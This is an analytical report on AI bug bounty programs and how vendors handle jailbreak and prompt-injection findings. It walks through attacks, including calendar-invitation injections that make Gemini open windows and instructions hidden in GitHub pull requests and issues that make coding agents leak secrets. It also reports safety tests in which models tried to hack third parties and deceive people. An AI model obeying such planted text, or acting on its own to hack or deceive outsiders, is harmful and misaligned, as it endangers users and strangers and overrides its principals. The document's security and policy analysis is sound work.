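Companies reject reports of ordinary jailbreaks partly because there is no end to them. Far fewer jailbreaks qualify if one technique must work on every question, and none did in Anthropic's first program. OpenAI's early programs limited costs further by promising the main prize only to the first person to succeed, so OpenAI also did not have to decide whether a second jailbreak was really new. Anthropic pays for each "novel" jailbreak, so its reviewers still have to decide that, but the universality requirement leaves them far fewer reports to judge.

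Fixed questions make success easier to measure. The company decided which answers were dangerous before the test began, so reviewers do not have to imagine what a criminal might do with them. Reviewers can also compare the result with what an unguarded model produces. Sharma and colleagues chose questions that would not themselves spread hazardous information, which reduces the risk that a bounty encourages people to collect it.

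Grading still requires judgment. Anthropic classified a jailbreak that needed changes for some questions as "borderline" universal. In the public challenge, its automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. These rates are small, but an error on a final question could decide who receives thousands of dollars. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short.

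A classifier also gives engineers something specific to repair. When further testing showed that judging questions and answers separately missed some attacks, Anthropic built the classifier that reads them together. In human tests, this cut successful attempts by more than half. But Anthropic published this redesign about a year after the first system, and the work was closer to the "substantial research" that OpenAI gives as a reason for excluding safety issues than to a quick bug fix. The closed programs are therefore better at counting and measuring jailbreaks than at getting them fixed.

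The companies may accept this because they benefit from these bounties even when nobody succeeds. An ordinary bounty that receives no reports proves little, since researchers may have been working on something else. Anthropic estimated how many hours its participants worked so that it could treat their failure as evidence about the safeguards. It used similar evidence when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. A program like this is partly a safety test, and a company that wants to release a more dangerous model has reason to pay for one even if it can't fix every flaw.

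### Who can take part and what they can publish

Both companies choose the participants, except in the public challenge. Anthropic said in 2024 and 2025 that inviting people let it respond to submissions promptly and give useful feedback, and it planned to open the first program more widely later. OpenAI invites people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also considers applications. In 2025, applicants had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak by accident therefore has to be admitted to a program before being paid for it.

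Participants also sign nondisclosure agreements. In Anthropic's program, they may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even a resolved one, and may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. Under OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 terms, the agreements covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. By contrast, OpenAI aims to allow publication of conventional flaws within 90 days.

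Anthropic says its agreement is meant to protect "Program confidentiality". Sharma and colleagues give a slightly more specific reason for leaving some details of the classifiers out of their paper, which is "to preserve system security". OpenAI states the condition in its announcements without explaining it. A company has an obvious reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since anybody could copy it. Publishing the questions would also let people prepare prompts that work only on the test.

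These reasons are weaker for jailbreaks that no longer work. Some delay is sensible, because a variation might still succeed or the original might work on another company's model. But permanent secrecy keeps that other company from learning about the weakness and prevents outsiders from checking whether the fix worked. Researchers often rely on publications to build a reputation, and under permanent secrecy they may have nothing to show for months of work except that they took part.

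Outside testers can publish useful findings without giving instructions to attackers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes an early variant of an OpenAI model, tested with its separate biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio was not competing for a bounty, and it reported missing refusals rather than a jailbreak technique. Still, the public learned that a safeguard had been weak and that OpenAI had responded. Companies that run bounties could allow similar summaries of resolved jailbreaks.

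Secrecy also makes public claims about jailbreaks harder to settle. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher shared examples of what he said was a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic answered that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said that the classifiers are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off. Anthropic may well be right, but readers cannot try the claimed jailbreak on its test because the questions and rubric are secret.

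Willison objected to the first program's goal, not its secrecy. He was disappointed that Anthropic asked for one universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also show "concerning gaps" in the protection. He is right about the gaps, since a person with some expertise might need only one missing answer. But Anthropic paid for partial success in that program and published how many questions each report answered. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's programs, where partial rewards are discretionary.

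### From biology to computer attacks

All the tests in the table above concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so a technique that reliably produced only instructions for fraud would not have qualified. In mid-2026, Anthropic added a channel for jailbreaks that help people attack computers.

*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, attributes a government ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 to a jailbreak that gave users access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. When the model returned, Anthropic launched a HackerOne program for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in it. The post calls this a major change in how companies regard jailbreaks.

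A fixed list of questions would suit this subject less well because the danger of an answer can change quickly. IT Brief New Zealand reports Anthropic's example of a software flaw. A jailbreak that helped an attacker find the flaw before its public disclosure would have been very useful to them, but it would offer no advantage now because scanners and existing models can find the same flaw.

Anthropic therefore drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic said a shared standard would help developers triage new findings and describe the risk consistently to governments. According to Quartz (2026), a jailbreak's severity on the scale depends on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into a usable tool, and how easy it is to discover. Under this scale, universality is a matter of degree, and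 a narrow jailbreak could still be serious if it gave many people a powerful new ability.

A jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources needed for an attack. Microsoft applies a similar test of effort and expertise to content issues. The severity criterion is the nearest thing to a bug bar for jailbreaks, and reviewers could apply it without first asking whether anyone can fix the flaw.

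## Hijacked agents that act on a user's behalf

An agent can act directly because its user has given it permission to send email, edit a calendar or operate devices at home, whereas a jailbreak produces text that a person still has to act on. In an unauthorized action, an attacker's text makes the model use those permissions to change something without the user's consent. Google calls these "rogue actions". One of its examples, reported by OODA Loop, is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

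Older rules covered such attacks only in part. Google's general program focuses on the confidentiality and integrity of user data, but a stranger who gets an assistant to unlock a door may not read or alter any data. Google's 2023 AI criteria covered more of these attacks because they accepted hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account or assets. Google listed rogue actions in its new AI program in October 2025, after researchers had shown the company what such an attack could do in a home.

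### A calendar invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants with calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Each assistant has a main model that plans the work and specialized agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Home and other services. Google allowed only the main model to start an agent and kept each agent's working context separate. But the main model had to read whatever an agent returned, including the event titles returned by the calendar agent.

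The attacker put instructions in the title of an invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title became part of the conversation. The instructions were to wait until the user wrote something like "thank you", and then to have the Google Home agent open the window. The delay got around Google's restrictions, because the main model itself started the Google Home agent when the user's next message arrived. The user thanked Gemini and the window opened. The attacker used other invitations to turn on a boiler and the lights.

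The attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to add the invitation. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting. They point out that a stricter setting would not stop a spouse, boss or colleague, who might have more reason than a stranger to find out where the victim is.

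The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes, which range from corrupting a single conversation to launching other apps on the user's phone. The evidence for them is uneven. The researchers relied on an earlier blog post for disinformation, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the researchers' email theft attack. They rated each scenario's risk to the user.

| Risk | Scenarios |
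|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, turning on a boiler, turning on lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file to the user's phone |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 scenarios are rated high or above, which is 71%, although the paper gives the figure as 73%.

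The researchers adapted their method from a security standard for cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction that the attack requires. As the researchers describe them, most of the attacks score 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, for an average of 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Taking a point off any one score would lower the likelihood to "likely", but the same ten scenarios would still rate high or above, so small disagreements about the scores would not change the overall finding.

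However, none of the six scores measures how often Gemini obeys the planted text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the attack, notes that a calendar query "isn't guaranteed" to trigger the instructions. "Very likely" therefore describes how easily someone could attempt the attack, not how often it would succeed.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses. It then required users to confirm sensitive actions more often, including those that control devices, and improved how it handles suspicious links and detects planted instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on their own accounts and filmed them. Google reran the original prompts and many variations to check its defenses. Even so, Miggo Security demonstrated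 another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much a set of five defenses, somewhat different from Google's, would help. They assumed that an attacker facing these defenses would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialized processors, knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. These requirements lower the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and no scenario rates above medium. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the attacker needed only a single server instead of a cluster, the score would rise to 1.33 and the window attack would rate high again.

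### Whether an action is worse than a theft

In flagship products, Google's maximum reward is higher for changing a victim's account or data than for stealing data. In standard products, the maximum is $15,000 for either, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft's severity table puts privileged actions in the same row as data theft, so neither ranks above the other.

Microsoft's approach seems safer as a general rule because the damage varies within each class. A user can restore a deleted meeting in a minute but can't make a stolen email private again. A hijacked agent unlocking a door may be worse than either. Nassi and colleagues rated deleting an event as medium and stealing emails as critical, the reverse of the order in Google's flagship rewards. Google's figures are maximums, though, so its reviewers can pay less for an action with minor consequences.

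The two classes also overlap. The researchers rated the window attack critical because of its effect on privacy, since someone could photograph the user through the open window. They rated the danger of burglary one level lower, as severe.

### Three coding agents on GitHub

GitHub Actions runs automatic jobs in response to events in a code repository, such as someone proposing a change (a pull request) or filing a bug report or other request (an issue). The repository's maintainers can give these jobs secret keys and access tokens. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), by security engineer Aonan Guan, describes how outsiders could hijack three AI agents that run in these jobs and make them reveal the secrets. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked with him on two of the attacks.

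| Agent | What the attacker writes | What the agent does | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Runs commands and posts keys in a comment | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue title and comments | Posts its own key in a comment | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | An issue with text that human readers can't see | Puts a file of tokens in a pull request | $500 |

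A reviewer could classify all three as data theft, although the attacker also made the agents run commands and publish material in someone else's repository. Stealing a token also gives the thief whatever permissions its owner granted it. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Code Security Review*, includes a sample setup that lets the job comment on pull requests but only read the code. Someone who stole the GitHub token from that setup could not use it to change the code, but a stolen Anthropic key would still let them use Claude at the owner's expense.

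With the Anthropic and Google tools, the attack can start as soon as someone opens a pull request or an issue. With Copilot, the victim has to assign the issue to the agent, but sees only a harmless request. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the attacker can hide the evidence of the Claude attack by restoring an innocent title, closing the pull request and deleting the agent's comment.

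By default, GitHub does not give secrets to jobs triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository, which limits who is exposed. Guan acknowledges this but notes that some projects have changed the setting. His tests show that the attacks work, but not how many repositories are vulnerable.

### Three payments and few repairs

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether he could use it to steal more sensitive data, and he showed that he could. In November, the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. Anthropic's later bounty rules offer the same sum for borderline reports that lead only to a documentation warning. But Anthropic rated this flaw critical and also blocked the command Guan used.

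Anthropic warns in its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before jobs run for outside contributors. This advice is useful, but it limits the tool to the code that least needs a security review. The sample setup on the same page starts a review for every pull request.

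Google responded by adding instructions to the agent's system prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek, in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that this left the agent with the same tools and the attacker with the same opportunity. He also said that the Claude attack would still work in principle with different commands, but that he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. He proposes giving each agent only the tools and secrets its task requires. For example, an agent that summarizes issues does not need a token that can change the repository.

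Before Guan's report, GitHub had done more than the others to protect secrets. It filtered them out of the commands Copilot ran, scanned Copilot's changes for tokens, and blocked most network connections. Guan got past all three defenses because the filter did not cover every running program, the scanner missed encoded tokens, and the firewall had to allow connections to GitHub itself, where Copilot delivers its work.

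GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that the flaw was a known issue and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026, although it still described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation". It also said the report had started "great internal discussions".

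According to Lyons, none of the companies published a security advisory, listed the flaws in the public CVE catalog, or answered her questions. Guan objected that some users had locked their setup to a vulnerable version and might never hear about the problem. The Next Web explains that vulnerability scanners will not flag a flaw that has no CVE identifier.

This is a good objection for the Anthropic and Google tools. Anthropic's sample setup always fetches the latest version, so people who copied it would get the fix, but those who pinned a specific version would not. The objection is weaker for Copilot Agent because it runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, so GitHub can change it for everyone at once.

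The Next Web suggests that companies hesitate because there is no established way to disclose prompt-injection flaws, which often have only partial fixes. That may explain the silence, but it does not justify it, because an advisory is more useful when a fix is incomplete and users have to provide the rest of the protection themselves. Microsoft had listed EchoLeak in the catalog a year earlier, even though customers had nothing to install. The Next Web also reports that another Anthropic tool, its Git MCP server, had three CVE identifiers for flaws that attackers could exploit through a repository's contents.

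### The 50% rule

OpenAI's safety bounty covers agent hijacking only if an attacker's text can "reliably hijack" a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser or ChatGPT agent, and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

Suppose an email makes an agent delete a user's files in 20% of attempts. A bug report about this attack would fail OpenAI's test, but an attacker who tried it 1,000 times could expect about 200 successes.

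The attacker can also try the same person more than once. If four independent emails each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether a researcher can submit four emails as one attack. If that is allowed, a weakness that fails the test with one email would pass with four.

Real attempts are not fully independent. OpenAI might block the email after the first hundred attempts, and the rest would all fail. Someone who never asks the agent about their inbox is no more exposed after four emails than after one. The expected total is still 200 if the average success rate stays at 20%, but the standard deviation could be much larger than it would be for independent attempts.

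A reviewer also has to estimate an attack's success rate from a limited number of runs, and the announcement sets no minimum. In ten runs, an attack that works 40% of the time would succeed at least five times in about 37% of tests. One that works 60% of the time would fall short in about 17% of tests. Whether an attack near the threshold qualifies would therefore depend partly on luck, which OpenAI could reduce by publishing how many runs it uses.

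Some threshold makes sense because reviewers cannot investigate every failure that a researcher saw once, and engineers need a working attack to test a fix. Skilled researchers may also be able to meet the threshold. The Next Web mentions a review of 78 studies in which attacks that adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 85% of the time against coding agents.

But if OpenAI reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, a fixed 50% threshold puts the attack out of scope even though it still works in two of every five attempts. The threshold is also the same however harmful the result is. A 20% chance of deleting someone's only copy of a file is worse than a 60% chance of adding a false appointment, but only the second meets the threshold. It would be better to lower the required rate for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse. Microsoft has more room to accept such attacks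 at low success rates, because it considers ease of exploitation when it sets severity and its table has no minimum success rate.

### Harmful actions without an attacker

An agent may also do harm without an outsider telling it to. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to deceive people.

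The testers had deliberately given the models internet access, had not told them to avoid using it, and had switched off the classifiers meant to stop cyberattacks. They were also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often a product with its normal safeguards would behave this way. It does show that an agent can try to harm people outside a test without anyone hijacking it.

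The victim test works poorly here because real people were at risk but there was no attacker. Microsoft's table rates prompt injections by what they allow "an attacker" to do, and Google's AI program lists kinds of attack. Neither clearly covers an agent that damages a stranger's project while carrying out its own user's task.

OpenAI's safety program has a category for other materially harmful agent actions, which doesn't require an attacker. The 50% rule appears only in the category for hijacked agents. But the program covers products, so a researcher who saw the behavior in a model without its usual safeguards would probably have to reproduce it in the agent that OpenAI's customers use.

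That could be difficult, because accidents may be rare. If an agent wrongly deleted a folder once in every 10,000 tasks and people gave it a million tasks a day, it would delete about 100 folders daily. Yet a researcher would need to run almost 7,000 tasks for an even chance of seeing it happen once. The company is more likely to learn of such a problem from its own logs and customer complaints than from a bounty. With an attacker's instructions, however, a researcher can trigger the failure on purpose.

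It can also be hard to tell whether an agent made a mistake or did what the user asked. If a researcher tells an agent to free up disk space and it deletes family photographs, the deletion may be a flaw in the agent even though the request was careless. Requiring material harm excludes trivial complaints, but reviewers must still decide what the user authorized.

The best argument for accepting these reports is that some repairs work whether or not there is an attacker. The defenses that Nassi and colleagues propose include a countdown before an action, with a button to cancel it, and a way to undo the action afterward. These would help the owner of the photographs as much as the victim of a malicious invitation, and engineers can add them without first finding out why the model went wrong. Nassi and colleagues also propose running a request with and without the outside material, and asking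 the user for confirmation if the results differ. This could catch a hijacked agent but would miss one that makes the same mistake in both runs.

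## Coding agents: known issues and actions the user approved

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Antigravity edits files and runs commands, often on a developer's computer. An attacker who uses text to hijack the agent may get the developer's passwords and source code. These attacks have an obvious victim, and engineers can often prevent them with conventional software. Companies still reject some reports, either because the user approved the action or because the company already knew about the flaw.

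### How a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code has several permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation. The main ones differ in how often the agent stops to ask.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking | What it still asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in the project folder and runs a few read-only commands | Edits, tests and other commands |
| Accept Edits | Also edits files in the folder, and creates, moves, copies or deletes them | Other commands, and anything outside the folder |
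| Auto | Takes actions that its rules allow or that a separate classifier judges safe | A limited set of actions |

When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, it also asks whether they trust the folder. A project's configuration files can list MCP servers for an agent to start, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, tested Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor CLI. All four could start a project's servers as soon as the user accepted the folder. The servers run with all of the user's privileges and can read files anywhere on the computer. Someone who downloads a stranger's project and presses Enter may therefore run the stranger's program before giving the agent any work.

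### Edits that other software executes

In its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic notes that Claude Code can change any file in its working folder when the user has turned on automatic acceptance of edits, and that other software may then execute those files. Anthropic holds the user who enabled the mode responsible and does not consider this a vulnerability. It does consider bypassing the prompt for running commands a vulnerability.

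Suppose a malicious web page tells Claude Code to add a line to a test script, and the developer's editor runs the tests whenever a file changes. The attacker's line runs even though the user never approved a command. Under Anthropic's note, a report of this attack earns no bounty. If the attacker instead got Claude Code to run the same line directly, without showing the required approval prompt, that would be a vulnerability. The damage would be the same, but only this second attack bypasses a check that the user had left on.

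This distinction is reasonable because Anthropic cannot know what every other program on the computer will do with a file. But users who accept edits automatically have asked to approve most commands, and many won't realize that an edit can have the same effect as a command.

Google's wording for Antigravity is more favorable to researchers. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes an exception in Google's list of known issues, where Google asks researchers to "please file a report" if automatic execution of terminal commands is off. In ndevtk's example, an agent changes the editor's settings files without a prompt, which causes the editor to run code. A researcher could argue that this falls under Google's exception, while Anthropic would probably blame the user for a similar attack in Accept Edits mode.

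Anthropic's argument about responsibility weakened in mid-August 2026, when the company made auto mode the default. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger then showed that asking Claude Code to summarize a web page could lead it to run an attacker's program. He tried three versions of the attack five times each, and each worked three or four times. Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee".

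That description of the classifier may be accurate, and Rehberger thinks users should rely on a sandbox instead. But under the May note, users are responsible because they *enable* a risky mode. Someone who keeps the default hasn't enabled anything, so Anthropic needs a different reason to hold them responsible.

### When the prompt names the wrong file

Approval is also a weak defense if the approval prompt misleads the user. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (2026) describes an attack in which a file in a project is a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. The agent asks to edit the project file, the user agrees, and the agent changes the sensitive file.

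Wiz, a security company, reported the problem to six vendors in February and March 2026. Google, Amazon and Cursor fixed it. The makers of Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix by July. Anthropic rejected the report within a day as "outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and then confirmed the edit.

Wiz answered that users can consent only if they have accurate information. In its test, Claude's reasoning identified the real file, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless one. Wiz's case about the prompt is strong, because even a user who read every word would have approved the wrong edit. Wiz did not claim to have the final answer on whether to protect users from deceptive projects or expect users to spot them, which it called a question of design philosophy.

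Anthropic's ruling was also hard to reconcile with its documentation. In late 2025, Anthropic told users on its *Security* page that Claude Code could write only inside the project folder, and called this "a clear security boundary". The attack crossed that boundary. By November 2026, Anthropic described the boundary as a permission prompt and warned that an approved command could write anywhere the user could. The newer description is more accurate, but it makes a similar report easier to reject because Anthropic now promises less.

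Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so either the warning did not appear in the case Wiz tested or one of the accounts is wrong.

### When a trusted project changes

A user trusts a folder once, but other people may keep changing its contents. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by Mindgard, another security company, describes a developer who downloads a colleague's latest changes and opens the agent as usual. If an attacker has used the colleague's account to alter the project's configuration, the agent runs the attacker's command without asking the developer again. Mindgard reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three declined to treat it as a vulnerability.

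| Tool | First trust prompt, as Utevsky found it | When the configuration changes later, according to Mindgard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks about the folder without mentioning MCP servers | Anthropic closed the report as Informative, since trust covers later contents |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | Not tested | OpenAI closed the report as Informational, partly because repeated prompts cause "approval fatigue" |
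| Google's Gemini CLI | Lists the project's MCP servers by name | Google closed the report as intended behavior |
| GitHub Copilot | Copilot CLI asks about the folder without mentioning MCP servers | In Visual Studio Code, the user must confirm a changed server |
| Cursor | Cursor CLI warns about MCP servers without listing them | Cursor fixed a similar flaw in 2025, within 13 days |

Mindgard proposes storing a fingerprint of these configuration files when the user grants trust and asking again if the fingerprint changes. People who see too many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, but Mindgard points out that the files rarely change once a project is set up, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. Codex already computed a fingerprint, so OpenAI had much of what it needed to do this.

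Anthropic expected users to catch malicious changes through code review. Mindgard replied that a reviewer could easily miss one altered word in a change to forty files, especially if they didn't know that the word starts a program.

The vendors could argue more convincingly that anyone who can change a project's configuration can usually change its code too, and the developer will probably run that code anyway. An extra prompt therefore protects less than Mindgard suggests. It would still help, because the agent runs the altered command on startup, before the developer can review the change.

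Anthropic's position on trust at least gives reviewers a clear rule. Anthropic treated a flaw that started MCP servers before the trust prompt as a vulnerability and patched it in 2025. It told Utevsky that a user who accepts the prompt has agreed to let the servers start. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but objects that the prompt doesn't explain what the user is accepting. The prompt once included a warning that a project's servers could execute code and an option to trust the folder with those servers disabled. Anthropic removed both in version 2.1.

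The rule also does not address jobs that run without a person present. When Claude Code reviews a proposed change on GitHub's servers, no trust prompt appears, so nobody consents. If reports are rejected because the user consented, that reason should not apply to these jobs, which outsiders can already hijack through text on GitHub.

### The Claude Desktop Extensions dispute

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described an attack that combined an extension that read the user's Google Calendar with one that could run commands on the computer. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". An event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude passed these instructions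 to the second extension.

LayerX, which sells browser security, gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. LayerX called the attack "zero-click" and reported that no confirmation prompt appeared.

Anthropic declined to fix it, and compared installing an MCP server to installing any other third-party software. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the victim must have deliberately installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". If that is right, the user saw no prompt because they had already chosen to run the tools without one. LayerX's score also makes the flaw sound more widespread than the evidence shows, since LayerX did not report how many of the 10,000 users had both kinds of extension and had turned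 the prompts off.

Geordie AI's *Technical advisory Claude Desktop Extensions tool chaining vulnerability* takes a position between the two. It concludes that one-click installation makes dangerous combinations easier to create but does not introduce a fundamentally new vulnerability.

Even so, a user who agrees to install a calendar reader and a command runner has not obviously agreed to let anyone who can add a calendar event run commands. Each tool works as advertised. The danger comes from Claude passing text between them, and Anthropic controls that step. Google responded to similar calendar attacks on Gemini by asking users to confirm sensitive actions more often. Anthropic could have done something similar, or at least warned users when they installed a risky combination. LayerX's Roy Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that would specify who must secure each layer of an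 AI tool. The vendor currently decides this when it writes its threat model, and users may learn of the decision only after somebody reports an attack.

LayerX, Wiz and Mindgard all received their rulings before Anthropic opened its public paid program in May. The May rules apply the same principle to automatic edits, so similar reports would probably earn nothing now.

### Antigravity's public list

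Google released Antigravity, an editor built around coding agents, in November 2025. Within about a week, Google had a public page of known issues for it. Willison (2025) noted that the page covered data exfiltration and code execution by prompt injection through Antigravity's browser agent. Google said it was working on fixes, and reports of these issues were not eligible for a reward.

Google seems to have written the list in response to reports. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger wrote that Google began documenting the issues publicly after researchers started sending them in. He described five weaknesses in Antigravity, which was based on code licensed from Windsurf, another coding tool. He had told Windsurf about some of the same flaws in May 2025, so those had been known for six months, though perhaps not to the people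 at Google who would have to fix them. He guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard.

The default settings made the problems worse. Mindgard lists three settings for terminal commands. "Off" runs only commands on the user's approved list, "Turbo" runs everything except commands on a forbidden list, and "Auto", the default, lets the agent decide. Rehberger also found that Antigravity gave users no way to approve individual MCP tool calls before they ran, which makes it hard to argue that users accepted the risk.

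Google's terms of use warned that Antigravity "is known to have certain security limitations" and listed data exfiltration and unauthorized code execution among the risks, according to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025). PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* demonstrated an attack in which instructions in a blog post made the agent steal credentials and code, and criticized Google for relying on a disclaimer. PromptArmor reports that users see a warning when they first open the product, in a passage that also appears in hackingblog.pages.dev's *Google Antigravity data exfiltration*. PromptArmor adds that Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background, where nobody is likely to notice an attack in time.

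Google's explanations were also inconsistent. Willison reported that, according to another researcher, Google had flagged a report of the exfiltration problem as intended behavior, which a company would not normally promise to fix. Researchers need to know whether a problem is a known issue or intended behavior, because a known issue should become eligible again if it returns after being fixed, while intended behavior never will.

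Despite the list, Google has fixed some problems in Antigravity, including the misleading prompt that Wiz reported. It also patched a critical flaw in a file-search tool that let attackers use prompt injection to bypass security restrictions and run code, according to OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026).

### Exclusions that researchers cannot check

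Microsoft's Copilot rules contain a broader exclusion than Google's list. Microsoft typically pays nothing for "vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". The rules do not name these patterns or give dates for the repairs. A researcher can search for public reports of a flaw before working on it, but cannot find out what Microsoft is investigating internally. The exclusion also applies to flaws for which Microsoft is still considering a repair and may never make one.

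Microsoft's program does not cover GitHub Copilot, although GitHub made a similar argument when it first closed Aonan Guan's report as a known issue.

Anthropic says in its rules that it is redesigning how Claude Code asks permission to run commands, and that it expects the redesign to fix many bypasses together. It still welcomes reports of bypasses, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the redesign will fix them. This could apply even to a bypass that no one else has reported. Researchers who want to be paid therefore know which area to avoid, but they can't tell whether the redesign covers a particular bypass, and Anthropic gives no completion date.

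### What would make an exclusion fair

The vendors have a good case for refusing to pay for known issues. A bounty buys information, and a company gains little from a report of something it already knows. If it paid anyway, people could submit issues copied from its own list of known issues. Several reports may also need only one fix. Rehberger and another researcher both reported that Antigravity could leak data by displaying an image, and 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* describes another theft by the same method. Paying for each report in full would mean paying three times for largely the same weakness. These reports would stop once Google closed the leak, whereas people keep finding new jailbreaks.

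Critics reply that the exclusion for known issues can remain in place after it is no longer justified. Users are exposed until the company fixes the problem, but the company has less reason to hurry because it no longer pays for each new demonstration. Listing known issues on a page for bug hunters does little for users, who have no reason to read it. The exclusion may also discourage researchers from examining a known weakness closely enough to find a worse version of it.

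A published list, a date for the repair and a warning in the product would answer most of these objections.

| Exclusion | Can researchers check it first? | Date for the repair | Warning to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Antigravity list | Yes | None in Willison's or Rehberger's account | In the terms and when the user first opens the product |
| Microsoft's "broad mitigations" | No | None | None attached to the exclusion |
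| Anthropic's permission redesign | Only the general category | None | General advice about prompt injection in the documentation |

Google's exclusion is the best and Microsoft's is the worst. Microsoft could name categories of flaw without explaining how to exploit them, as Google did, though it may be worried that a list would help attackers.

None of the three exclusions has an end date, which is probably the most useful of the missing details. A company could, for example, exclude a known issue for 90 days, then pay for the next good report if the attack still worked. It would save money on duplicate reports during the repair, but a long delay would cost it money. Complicated repairs might need more time, in which case the company could publish a new date and its reason for the extension.

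If Google added an issue to Antigravity's known-issues page because a researcher had just reported it, that researcher should still be eligible for a reward, since their report is what made later ones redundant. Anthropic applies the policy that was in force when a report was submitted, which would protect researchers in this position.

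## Extracting memorized training data

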